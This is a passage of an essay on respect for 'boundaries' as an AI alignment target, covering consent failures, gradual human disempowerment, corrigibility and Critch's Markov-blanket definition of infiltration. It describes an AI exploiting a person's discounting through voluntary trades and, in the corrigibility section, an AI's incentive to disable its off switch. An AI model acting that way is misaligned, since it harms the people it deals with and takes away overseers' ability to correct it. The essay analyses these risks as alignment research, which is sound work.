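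Persuasion therefore supports the case for shared values, because an AI that cared about the farmer wouldn't want to talk him into something against his interests. It doesn't support the case for obedience, because an obedient AI would persuade people on behalf of whoever controls it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could strengthen whoever can afford to deploy it, or the companies that build it and decide which positions it will argue for.

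### Deals that people regret

One reader of *Gaming the Future* objected that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans, and predicted that humans would end up in the orangutans' position. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the orangutans never agreed to have their forests cleared. The Foresight Institute blames such treatment of animals on the lack of any arrangement for consent between species. The reader's stronger objection is that people make systematic mistakes, so they can accept trades that leave them worse off by any common-sense standard. Telling the good trades from the bad would require solving the key parts of the value alignment problem, which Foresight hoped to avoid.

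Consent can fail in this way when people give too much weight to what they can have immediately, as economists have found many do. Carol, for example, counts any money she can't have today at 70% of its value, and somebody owes her £100 in 30 days. An AI system offers to swap this for £105 in 31 days. Both sums are in the future, so she compares £70 with £73.50 and accepts. On day 30, the AI offers her £80 immediately in place of the £105 due the next day. She compares £80 with £73.50 and accepts again. She now has £80 on the day when she would have had £100. The AI never lied to her or threatened her, and she preferred each deal when she made it.

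Some protections against this need no theory of value. Anyone who keeps Carol's accounts can see that she has given up £100 for £80 on the same day. Many countries give buyers a few days to cancel certain contracts, and regulators could extend such rules to deals with AI systems. But accounts can reveal a mistake only when the gain and the loss are measured in the same units. If Carol sells a farm and spends the money on years with an AI companion, her friends may disagree about whether she chose badly, and they can't settle it by checking her accounts.

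The Foresight Institute hopes that people will have AI assistants to negotiate for them. An assistant could warn Carol about both swaps, and perhaps about the farm, but only if it wants what she wants or faithfully follows her instructions. So this reply relies on the assistant being value-aligned or corrigible. The problem is smaller, though, because the assistant has to suit only Carol, and nobody has to choose a blend of everybody's values.

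Another option is to rule out the sale of some things. Most legal systems won't enforce a contract that makes a person a slave, and a society could treat the sale of votes or of a minimum amount of land the same way. The *compilation* notes that consent doesn't always cancel a violation, which leaves room for such rules. They would override the wishes of some people who want to sell, and somebody would have to decide what the rules cover. But with these rules, people could make many bad deals and still survive. The objection is therefore strong against Foresight's claim that consent makes people better off, and weaker against the claim that respect for boundaries keeps them alive.

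### Losing influence without a violation

Kulveit and colleagues also argue, much more broadly, that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to run. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers to spread it, which limits how much it can harm them. If AI systems do most of the work, guard the streets and write the songs, these pressures weaken, even if elections and courts continue.

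This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds that the change may begin before any AI system works alone. People would first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, economically important work could drift away from those values while people still do part of it.

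Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The relative kind could feel comfortable. Suppose the part of the economy that serves machines starts at 1% of the total and grows by 20% a year, while the part that serves people grows by 2%. The two parts are the same size after about 28 years. After 60 years, the human part has more than tripled but is only about 0.6% of the whole. People would never have become poorer, but they would have very little say over what the economy does next.

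Remedies in one part of society can weaken people's position in another. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares an automated country to a state that lives on oil revenue and so has less reason to look after its citizens. It calls for introducing the tax before governments lose that incentive altogether. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could replace lost wages, but warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

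Critch has a similar fear. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, an October 2024 post, he put the chance that humanity survives the development of AI at about 15%. He gave 35% to extinction after people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general abilities, and a further 50% to extinction through what he calls *industrial dehumanization*. In this scenario, a human economy, which includes health care, farming, education and entertainment, gives way to a machine economy of mining, construction, manufacturing and freight. Once the machine economy can sustain itself, people die of pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination.

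He expects the process to be "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans". He thinks between 1% and 10% of people will tolerate it and gain power from it until AI systems replace them too, some because they are chasing short-term profit and some because they regard AI systems as humanity's children. He says he has talked to hundreds of colleagues in AI, and guesses that more than 1% of developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would be content for AI to replace humanity. These are one man's impressions, but he is the main theorist of boundaries, and they lead him to say that making AI systems obedient won't solve the problem, because some of the people giving the orders don't mind if humanity ends.

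Several writers doubt that events would unfold this way. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they leave out the political movements and open conflict that arise when societies come to fear a technology. Such conflict might begin before the feared AI systems exist, because people act on what they expect. This makes a quiet slide into disempowerment less likely, though a violent struggle over AI would also be worrying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment becomes permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those means are also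 at risk, since a government with advanced AI could predict a protest and shut it down before it became effective.

Critch wants to keep people powerful by building up industries that serve them, such as health care, which would then lobby for humans. In the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the LessWrong version of his post, a reader asked how people could keep rules in their favor without economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said that humans must sustain some power over machines to avoid extinction. Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. In this commenter's view, people don't yet agree that the danger is real or on what to do about it, and AI systems might help them agree.

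The boundary approach can partly answer this objection. A small group that welcomes the end of humanity can consent only for itself, and poisoned air would harm everyone else too. AI systems that really respected bodies and homes, with the added conditions on air and water, would have to stop before the pollution became lethal. But they could still outbid people for food and land, and the rule doesn't protect a person's share of influence. The boundary approach seems weakest here, though the argument is nearly as serious a problem for its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, because the drift can occur while each system does what its owner asked. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. An AI that cared about humanity as a whole might refuse to take part, but it would be competing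 with systems that didn't refuse.

### Corrigibility as a rival minimal target

Some supporters of corrigibility consider it even easier to achieve than respect for boundaries. Because people can correct a corrigible system, they could tell it to change course if the river filled with chemicals or the tenants had nowhere to live. A system with a fixed specification of boundaries would keep following it while the harm continued. In an online discussion, one commenter also objected that writing boundaries into an AI system now would dictate the future to the people who will live in it. The commenter asked why, if the aim is to respect the preferences of future beings, that shouldn't be the target.

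Dalrymple presumably called corrigibility "anti-natural" because an AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to resist correction. For example, a system might earn 100 points for finishing a job and none if its operators switch it off first. If there is a 10% chance that they will, the system expects 90 points if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it disables the switch. Engineers could try to remove this incentive by also awarding 100 points for a shutdown, which would make the system indifferent to being switched off. Soares and colleagues explained in 2015 why such schemes are fragile. An indifferent system has no reason to keep the switch working or to report a loose wire, and if the award for a shutdown is slightly too high, the system will try to get its operators to switch it off.

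The same calculation can lead a system to cross boundaries, though, if a boundary rule is only a penalty in its score, like the fine on the repair robot that breaks into houses. Engineers would have to make the rule a real constraint, and they might try to do the same with deference to the off switch. So Dalrymple's contrast needs some other support. He may have meant that agents in nature often leave one another's interiors alone, while hardly any let strangers rewrite their goals, but he doesn't spell this out in his brief comment.

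Yudkowsky has described two basic approaches to alignment: building a system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, or building a corrigible one, which lets people correct it. Ordinary people fit neither description. They have different aims from their neighbours, and they would fight anyone who tried to kill or brainwash them, but very few try to take over the world. A system that respected boundaries would be a third kind of agent. Human society is evidence that such agents can live together, but it is weaker evidence that a superhuman AI could live with people, because people are roughly equal in strength and have police.

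Boundaries might also fill a gap in corrigibility. An obedient system can do terrible things to third parties on its operators' orders, and a boundary rule would require it to refuse. It could refuse and still be corrigible, since refusing to act is different from resisting shutdown. The combination fails if the operators are malicious, because a system that lets them rewrite its goals will let them delete the boundary rule. The combination works better against operators who are careless or don't foresee what an order will do to somebody else.

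In the same online discussion, another commenter defended boundaries as a safeguard in case value alignment or corrigibility partly fails. Boundaries would add little if developers got the values exactly right, but if the values were slightly wrong, an AI system optimizing hard for them might remake people to fit them, and boundaries around each person would limit the damage. The commenter thought boundaries should be in place before any powerful optimization begins to change people, because people differ and an AI system's early attempts to improve their lives won't be very subtle. On this view, respect for boundaries is one part of human values and is easier to instil than the whole.

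Respecting boundaries seems most defensible as a second protection alongside value alignment. This role avoids most of the objections above because boundaries no longer have to be enough on their own. How much the second protection helps depends on how often the two fail together. If value alignment has a 20% chance of failing and the boundary rule independently has a 30% chance, both fail only 6% of the time. But developers would probably instil both through the same training, and a flaw that corrupted one might corrupt the other. If the boundary rule failed in 80% of the cases where value alignment failed, both would fail 16% of the time, not much better than the 20% risk with no boundary rule.

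## A mathematical definition of a boundary and the objections to it

Respect for boundaries can back up other safeguards only if engineers can state the rule precisely enough to train a system on it and check the result. Critch makes the most developed attempt in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He starts from Markov blankets, a tool from statistics, and measures in bits how much influence crosses a boundary without going through its proper channels.

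### Markov blankets

Suppose a woman works in a windowless office and knows the weather only from a screen that shows the outdoor temperature. The weather affects whether she takes a coat only through the screen, so if you know what the screen showed, learning the real temperature won't help you predict her choice. The screen's reading is a *Markov blanket* between the weather and her decision. In general, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, make the variables on one side statistically independent of those on the other. If a friend also phones to warn her about snow, the blanket has to include the phone call.

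The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea for *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. A node's blanket consists of its parents (the nodes with arrows leading to it), its children (the nodes its own arrows lead to) and its children's other parents. The other parents are included because they can provide information about the node once you know the value of a child they share. Suppose that either a burglar or a cat can set off an alarm, and that the two are unrelated. Once you know that the alarm rang, hearing that the cat was in the hall makes a burglar less likely, so the cat belongs to the burglar's blanket.

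The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues later applied blankets to living things. In their model, sensory states carry influence inward and active states carry it outward, and together they separate an organism's interior from the world. Friston holds that organisms minimise *free energy*, roughly a measure of how much their observations surprise them. Critch arrived at an almost identical diagram but rejects this assumption. He thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough, and last because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers.

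### Critch's definition

Critch describes the whole world as a Markov chain, which means that its next state depends, perhaps with some randomness, only on its present state. He splits the state of the world at each moment into four parts. For a person they might be:

- V, the *viscera*: the brain, blood and other organs;
- P, the *passive boundary*: features that the outside mainly controls, such as the light on the retina, which Critch interprets as perceptions;
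- A, the *active boundary*: features that the viscera mainly control, such as movements of the hands and mouth, which he interprets as actions;
- E, the environment: everything else.

Each complete state of the world must match exactly one combination of V, P, A and E, so the split leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice.

If the boundary is perfect, the environment can't directly affect the viscera or the actions. It can only change the perceptions, which affect the viscera a moment later. Likewise, the viscera can affect the environment and the perceptions only through actions. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks using *conditional mutual information*. The expression I(X ; Y | Z) stands for the number of bits you learn about X from Y if you already know Z. With a prime marking the next moment, his two measures are:

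Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Suppose an observer knows everything about a woman's interior, actions and perceptions at one moment and wants to predict her interior and actions at the next. Infiltration is how much the prediction would improve if the observer also knew about the rest of the world. If she is lying under a radiotherapy machine, knowing whether it is on would help, because the beam passes through her skin and damages cells inside her. Exfiltration is how much knowing her interior would improve a prediction of what happens outside her, if the observer already knew her surroundings, actions and perceptions. If a scanner is reading her brain, knowing her thoughts would help predict what appears on its screen.

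"Agg" stands for a way of combining all the moments into one figure, and Critch mentions an average, a discounted average and a maximum. The choice matters for safety. Suppose an AI system crosses a person's boundary by 1 bit, once in a million moments. The average is a millionth of a bit, which is easy to overlook, while the maximum is 1 bit. But the maximum would still be 1 bit if the system crossed the boundary by 1 bit ten thousand times.

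The length of a time step also matters, although Critch leaves it for later work and doesn't think it is crucial. Suppose each step lasts an hour. At nine o'clock a newspaper is on the woman's doormat, and by ten she has read it. Her perceptions at nine didn't include the headlines, so knowing what was on the doormat helps to predict what she thinks at ten, and ordinary reading counts as infiltration. With steps of a millisecond, the light from the page reaches her eyes in one step and affects her brain in later ones, so the problem goes away. The steps therefore have to be shorter than the time a signal takes to pass through the boundary, which differs between a cell and a country.

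### A worked example

Infiltration is easy to calculate in a very small world. Let E and P be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The next state of the interior, V′, copies E with probability *q* and copies P otherwise, while V and A never vary. When *q* is 0 the boundary is perfect, and when *q* is 1 the environment alone determines the interior's next state.

Suppose an observer knows P but not E. V′ differs from P only if it copies E, which has probability *q*, and E differs from P, which has probability one half, so the chance of a difference is *q*/2. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability *x*, in bits, is its *binary entropy*, h(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂ (1 − *x*), which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. The observer's uncertainty about V′ is therefore h(*q*/2).

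Now the observer learns E. Half the time E equals P, and V′ has to equal both, so no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time, V′ depends on which one it copies, and the uncertainty is h(*q*). The average is h(*q*)/2, and infiltration is the amount by which learning E has reduced the observer's uncertainty:

Infiltration = h(*q*/2) − h(*q*)/2

| Chance that the interior copies E (*q*) | Uncertainty before learning E | Uncertainty after learning E | Infiltration |
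|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.234 | about 0.05 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.500 | about 0.31 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

Infiltration measures how much influence bypasses the passive boundary, which is different from harm. If someone lies to the person by always setting P to the opposite of E, and the interior always copies P, the interior is wrong every time. Infiltration is still zero, because E gives no further information about the interior once P is known. Persuasion through an open channel scores zero for the same reason. If an implant writes the true value of E directly into the interior, the interior is right every time, but infiltration is 1 bit, the highest possible score in this world.

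A predictable crossing also scores lower than an unpredictable one. Suppose the environment always writes into the interior, but E is 1 on 99% of occasions. Infiltration is then about 0.08 bits, and if E is always 1, it is zero. So an implant that was certain to give its owner the same electric shock every second would count as zero infiltration. Engineers could avoid this by measuring the *channel capacity*, which is the most information the environment could send into the interior under any probabilities for E. It stays at 1 bit however often E is 1. Critch's formula takes the probabilities as given, so it needs an addition like this before anyone could use it to forbid harm.

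### Decision rules and consent

Critch's definition of a living system requires a boundary, and it requires the boundary and viscera together to make decisions that keep the system going as a living system. He represents these decisions by a *decision rule*, which takes V, A and P as inputs and gives probabilities for V′ and A′. E is not an input, so the rule describes the system as if the outside could affect it only through its perceptions.

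If a rule fits perfectly, infiltration must be zero. A perfect rule gives the right probabilities for V′ and A′ from V, A and P alone, so learning E doesn't improve the prediction. In the worked example, "copy P" is a perfect rule when *q* is 0. When *q* is 0.1, the best rule is "match P with probability 95%". The true probability is 100% when E agrees with P and 90% when it doesn't, and no rule that leaves out E can give both figures. One of the ways Critch suggests of measuring a rule's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra surprise from predicting with the wrong probabilities. By this measure, the best rule's error is about 0.05 bits, exactly the infiltration in the table.

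The error measures how well the rule predicts the system, not how good the system's decisions are, so a gambler who bets his rent on red every Friday follows a rule that fits very well. But the rule also has to keep fitting, which limits how self-destructive a system can be, since a bacterium that swims into bleach soon stops following any rule. Critch defines a matching *situation rule* for the environment, which predicts P′ and E′ from A, P and E, and says that an organism survives only if neither its own choices nor its surroundings make these rules too inaccurate.

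He then uses the decision rule to explain how one organism can cross another's boundary without violating it. He returns to the example of two single-celled organisms that exchange DNA, which he calls Alex and Bailey. If Alex opens its boundary in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open its boundary too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. This is the closest Critch's theory comes to defining consent, though he states it in words, not as a formula.

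A decision rule describes only what a system does, not whether its decisions are valid. Many viruses enter a cell by attaching to a receptor that the cell uses for some other purpose, and the cell then takes them in, which accords with its decision rule at that moment. Critch can still object that the rule stops fitting once the virus destroys the cell. But when a swindler talks a pensioner into signing over her house, the rule fits throughout, because she decides to sign and goes on making decisions afterwards. To count this as a violation, the theory would need an account of which decisions are valid, a question lawyers have worked on for centuries under headings such as fraud, duress and undue influence.

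### Whether blankets belong to the world or to the model

Critch wants boundaries to be features of the world that different observers can agree on. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that Markov blankets can't establish such boundaries on their own. They distinguish *Pearl blankets*, which are properties of a scientist's model, from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be real boundaries such as the edge of a cell. In their view, Friston and his followers have moved from the first to the second without justification.

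Their main example is Friston's 2013 simulation of how life might begin. Particles drift in a fluid and affect one another at short range through Newtonian and electrochemical forces. At the end, Friston records which particles affect which electrochemically and labels the eight most densely connected ones "internal". He then traces their parents, children and children's other parents, which form a shell around them that looks like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that short-range forces would be expected to produce a shell, and they ask why Friston counted the electrochemical forces but not the Newtonian ones. Friston also identified the blanket only after choosing which particles were inside it.

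They give the knee-jerk reflex as a simpler case of this problem. A doctor's hammer makes the neurons in a patient's spine fire, and so can a command from the patient's brain. If you take the brain's command as internal, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is the child's other parent. The hammer therefore becomes part of the patient's blanket, although nobody would call it part of the patient. Making the spinal neurons internal doesn't help, because the leg's movement is then the child, and somebody else's kick, which could cause the same movement, joins the blanket. The result also depends on how detailed the model is. The hammer really strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, and a modeller can always add another link to the chain.

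Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Critch, who calculates how much a proposed division of the world leaks rather than deriving the inside from a network diagram. Observers can then compare divisions and prefer the one that leaks least. But some useless divisions score perfectly. If the viscera contain the whole world and the environment is empty, infiltration is zero because there is no outside to leak in. Something besides the score has to rule out such cases, and the condition about decisions does so only partly, since the whole world also continues according to a rule.

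A philosopher who replied to Bruineberg and colleagues argued that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary, and that the extra assumptions needed to pick one aren't arbitrary. This is a fair answer for scientists, who can choose the boundary that suits their question. But an AI system that has to respect boundaries needs a specific boundary to respect, and the people on either side may disagree about which.

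### Boundaries that move

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories of agents, set out a different objection, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates it with a grasshopper that may jump left or right, depending on what it notices. Suppose a Bayesian network has one node for the physical state of each small region of a field at each moment. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes, so a modeller has to choose it without knowing which way the grasshopper will jump. A blanket that encloses both landing places also encloses some empty air, and one that encloses neither no longer contains the grasshopper after the jump.

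Demski thought the argument applied to almost anything worth calling an agent, since agents respond to what happens around them. A modeller could avoid the problem by using a single node to represent the grasshopper wherever it goes. But the modeller would then have to identify the grasshopper first, so the blanket wouldn't help to identify it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this applies only to a narrow kind of blanket, one made by cutting a network into pieces. More generally, a blanket can be any variable that makes one set of variables independent of another. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin" is a valid variable, even though you have to read it from a different part of the field after each jump. Wentworth then objected to his own reply that anyone who can define such a variable seems to already know where the grasshopper is. He still thought that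 agents' boundaries were basically Markov blankets, but concluded that the simplest theory lacks some account of where the agent is.

Demski didn't accept the rejoinder, because knowing that skin temperature and a few other variables form a blanket doesn't tell you where the skin is. He did withdraw his original argument, which had wrongly assumed that the blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. But dropping that assumption leaves a gap in Critch's theory, which needs causes to distinguish actions from perceptions. If the variables can be anything, it is unclear what it means for one to cause another.

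A commenter suggested closing the gap with *causal abstraction*. This means building a simple model with variables such as the grasshopper's hunger and position, and linking it to the detailed physical model so that a change in one has the matching effect in the other. For example, warming the patch of field under the grasshopper in the detailed model should raise its skin temperature in the simple one. The commenter also noted that Critch's definition is more flexible than the networks Demski criticized. Critch derives V, A, P and E from the state of the whole world, so in principle they can follow an agent as it moves. But Critch doesn't explain how to derive them for a real animal or person.

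### Actions, perceptions and time

Scott Garrabrant called Critch's post the best thing he had read on LessWrong in a year. He had thought of boundaries as symmetrical, because a blanket that separates the inside from the outside also separates the outside from the inside. He already knew this was a mistake, but Critch's arrows showed him how much it mattered. He had doubts about dividing a boundary into active and passive parts, because some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither, and he suggested letting the two parts overlap.

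The pressure on a fingertip depends both on how hard the person pushes and on what she touches. Critch proposed assigning each such feature to whichever side controls it more, according to the *Shapley value*, a method for dividing credit between contributors. For example, the person's interior alone might account for 0.2 of the variation in the pressure, the environment alone for 0.4, and the two together for all of it. The interior then adds 0.2 when counted first and 0.6 when counted after the environment, so its share is the average, 0.4. The environment gets the remaining 0.6, so the pressure counts as a perception.

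The method gives an answer unless there is an exact tie, but a small change in the figures would reclassify the pressure as an action. Infiltration includes the environment's influence on the next moment's actions, so whenever the woman reached for a table in the dark, the table would then help determine her "action", and touching it would count as infiltration. An AI system using this measure could therefore treat the same touch as harmless or as an intrusion, depending on a small difference in the figures.

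Garrabrant also objected to the theory's treatment of time. Critch models the world as a single line of moments, knowingly leaving out relativity and quantum mechanics, and describes a system that persists along it. Garrabrant thinks time is mostly a matter of one thing screening off another, as the present screens off the past from the future. Since boundaries also consist mostly of screening off, he thinks a theory of boundaries in particular shouldn't take time for granted. He said that he had little idea how to do better, and that he wished the model were slightly different rather than thinking it contained errors.

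He also suggested that the boundary should count as part of both the agent and the environment. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) adopts something similar. In its model, an agent and its environment affect each other only through a "port" that each of them has. The agent's next state is independent of the environment's present state, given the agent's present state and the environment's port. This is the same condition as zero infiltration if the environment's port is treated as perception. But the model assumes that the condition holds exactly, for a boundary and scale that the modeller has chosen, so it presupposes an answer to the question that worried Demski and Bruineberg. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) likewise defines a "boundaried Markov process" for agents inside a computer, where a programmer can define the edge.

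### Too many blankets

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find moving boundaries in data. Beck and Ramstead work in the tradition that Friston began, but they accept much of the criticism of it. They point out that every particle has a blanket at every moment, so having a blanket can't be what makes something an object. The number of possible blankets also grows very quickly with the number of particles. If each of 100 particles could be inside an object, on its boundary or outside it, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ ways to label them, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, though not all of these would be valid blankets. Finding Markov blankets is *NP-hard* even when nothing moves, so no known method is fast in every large case.

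Beck and Ramstead choose between blankets with an algorithm that labels each element of a system as internal, boundary or environment. The labels can change over time, but an element can't go from internal to environment without first being part of the boundary. The algorithm looks for the labelling that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

They tested it on Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a ball swings into a row of hanging balls and another swings out at the far end. An older method that assumed fixed blankets picked out the middle ball no matter which balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly still balls as the environment. Its next most common solution treated the still balls as the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other.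 The researchers regard both solutions as sensible, since people also see the toy in both ways.

Two good descriptions of an object are more useful than one in physics, but they are a problem for a system that has to respect boundaries, because the same push can stay outside the object in one description and reach inside it in the other. Running the algorithm on a household might similarly pick out four people, one family, or a parent and baby who are rarely apart. Critch's point that rivals would calculate the same number of bits assumes they already agree on where the boundary is.

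The algorithm also handled a flame moving along a fuse, an object whose matter is constantly changing. It usually labelled the burning zone as the object, but in some runs it picked out the burned part of the fuse behind it. In a simulation of a cell-like cluster of particles, the researchers allowed for up to 11 objects and the algorithm found five. Two of the five were the cell's outer layer before and after it grew rotating arms. A system that identified the people it protected this way might lose track of a child who grew up. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and data compression, not that their labels reveal what really exists.

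### Finding agents

Nobody needs a flame's consent to cross its boundary, so an AI system would have to find out which bounded things are agents, or at least which ones matter. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on experiments. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

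In the simplest case, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by going right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% by going left. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and let the mouse learn this, it switches to going left, which is now the better choice. Left also becomes better if they keep the original cheese probabilities but change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. The mouse counts as an agent because it changes its behaviour when the consequences change, and the experimenters can tell what it wants because it follows the cheese.

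By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the machine on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. By the same reasoning, an AI system that has finished training and no longer adapts isn't generally an agent, although its training process is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight about where simple systems get their goals. But it makes the test an awkward guide to whose boundaries matter. A person in a coma wouldn't adapt to anything, but most people would still want an AI system to leave her body alone.

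To apply the test, somebody must also choose the variables and know how to measure and change them. The choice of variables can affect how many agents the test finds. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design for AI systems in which one part, the critic, estimates the rewards of possible actions and another, the actor, picks the action with the best estimate. Their method finds two agents, but a less detailed diagram of the same system has only one. The experiments are also intrusive when the subjects are people. To learn whether somebody is an agent, an AI system might have to change the consequences of her actions and see what she does, perhaps before it knows that it should ask for her consent.

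Recent work looks for agents in other ways. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also uses the thermostat, to argue that behaviour alone can't settle whether something is an agent. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) separates two questions that people tend to merge: whether there is a stable inside and outside, with an interface that the inside can control, and whether the choices made at that interface affect what happens outside. The paper measures this effect by channel capacity and warns of false positives. For example, a street light that comes on at dusk might seem to choose when to light up if the modeller mistakes its timetable for an action.

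In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) try to find agents by observation alone. They propose that an AI system can recognise another agent by checking whether something like its own way of acting would explain what it sees. In their experiment, one AI system learned to collect food in a 15-by-15 grid. A copy of it then watched a different agent heading for one edge of the grid, alongside a decoy that wandered at random. The copy had to predict what would happen next on the assumption that an agent was choosing actions, with a penalty for straying far from what it had learned in the food game.

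To test whether the copy had learned from the agent rather than the decoy, the researchers let it play the edge game. Over five runs, after 35 rounds, it did far better than a random walk and came close to the agent it had watched. The evidence that it could tell the agent from the decoy is indirect, because it never had to identify either of them. Kuhn and colleagues call the results early and list what they haven't tested, including several real agents at once, a world the system can only partly see, and agents very different from the one it starts from.

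The last of these matters most for people. If an AI system recognises agents by their resemblance to itself, it may miss those whose bodies, speeds and goals are very different from its own. The researchers also want the system to combine the aims it infers in others with its own. That would give it a reason to help the agents it finds, which is closer to value alignment than to respecting their boundaries.

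## Where the boundary lies for a person, an institution and a program

Algorithms that search for boundaries find too many, so someone has to specify which one is a person's or a company's before an AI system can respect it. Philosophers distinguish *bona fide* boundaries, which follow some physical break, from *fiat* boundaries, which exist because people drew them. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) are the coastline of Britain (bona fide) and the Mason-Dixon line between Maryland and Pennsylvania (fiat).

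A fiat boundary isn't necessarily vague. The logician Gottlob Frege argued that the North Sea is no less real even though people chose which part of the water to call by that name. Once surveyors had drawn the Mason-Dixon line, anyone could check which side of it a house stood on. People can agree on exactly where such a line runs while disagreeing about whether it should run there.

### A person's body, mind and belongings

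Skin is the nearest thing a person has to a bona fide boundary, and an observer could locate it without knowing any law. But it is a poor guide to what counts as a violation. Food, sound and other people's breath enter the body all day without wronging anyone. A stranger's elbow that is a nuisance on a crowded train would be an affront in an empty carriage.

The edge of the mind is harder to find. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy places it at the senses and, for outgoing signals, mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's commands to the muscles arrive. Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that a living thing has many such edges at once, that they move, and that which one a theorist chooses depends on what they want to explain. Clark and David Chalmers had earlier imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other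 people consult their memory. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, tearing out a page is more like an injury than a theft. An AI system can leave the notebook alone without settling this question, because the notebook is Otto's property either way.

Otto's hospital file, by contrast, sits on the hospital's server, behind its firewall, and no measurement of the information flowing in and out of Otto would place it inside him. Patients have a say over who reads such files because legislators gave them one, and how much say they have differs between countries. Otto's claim to his home also rests only on law.

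### The surgeon and the rules of consent

Knowing that a person's boundary is their skin doesn't tell an AI system when someone may cut it. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple used the example of a surgeon removing a tumour to explain why a theory of boundaries also needs boundary protocols. A surgeon's scalpel and a mugger's knife both cut the skin, and a measure of infiltration could give them similar scores.

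The difference is that the patient agreed beforehand to this operation, by this surgical team, after hearing about the risks, and she could have changed her mind until the anaesthetic took effect. She agreed to have the tumour removed, but not to give up a healthy kidney that another patient needs. While she is unconscious she can neither agree nor refuse, so the surgeons have to rely on her earlier consent. Many consent forms also let them do more if they find something that would otherwise kill her.

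An AI guard with access to the hospital's records could check most of this, including who the patient is, what she signed and when. It would have more trouble checking whether she understood what she signed. Dalrymple thinks Critch's full idea of boundary protocols, if it works out, would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries.

Medical researchers already work under a written protocol of this kind. The Belmont Report of 1979, which Critch cites as a precedent, includes two duties under "respect for persons": to treat people as able to decide for themselves, and to protect those who are less able to. It divides valid consent into three elements (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*).

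- *Information*: researchers must say what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. This is more than a patient would need to hear, because a volunteer takes risks for the sake of other people's knowledge.
- *Comprehension*: researchers must make sure that the volunteer has understood, if necessary by testing her. Rushed or disorganised explanations can spoil her consent.
- *Voluntariness*: nobody may obtain agreement by threats or by "undue influence", such as an excessive reward. An ordinary payment may also be undue influence if the volunteer is especially vulnerable.

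The rule against rushing applies to AI systems, since the chatbots that out-argued expert debaters did so through the speed and length of their replies. The other elements are harder to turn into a test. After nearly four years of work on these questions, the commissioners still thought it impossible to state precisely "where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins." They gave prisoners as an example. Respect for persons is a reason not to bar prisoners from volunteering for research, because that denies them a choice other people have, but it is also a reason not to accept them, because that may exploit the pressures of prison life.

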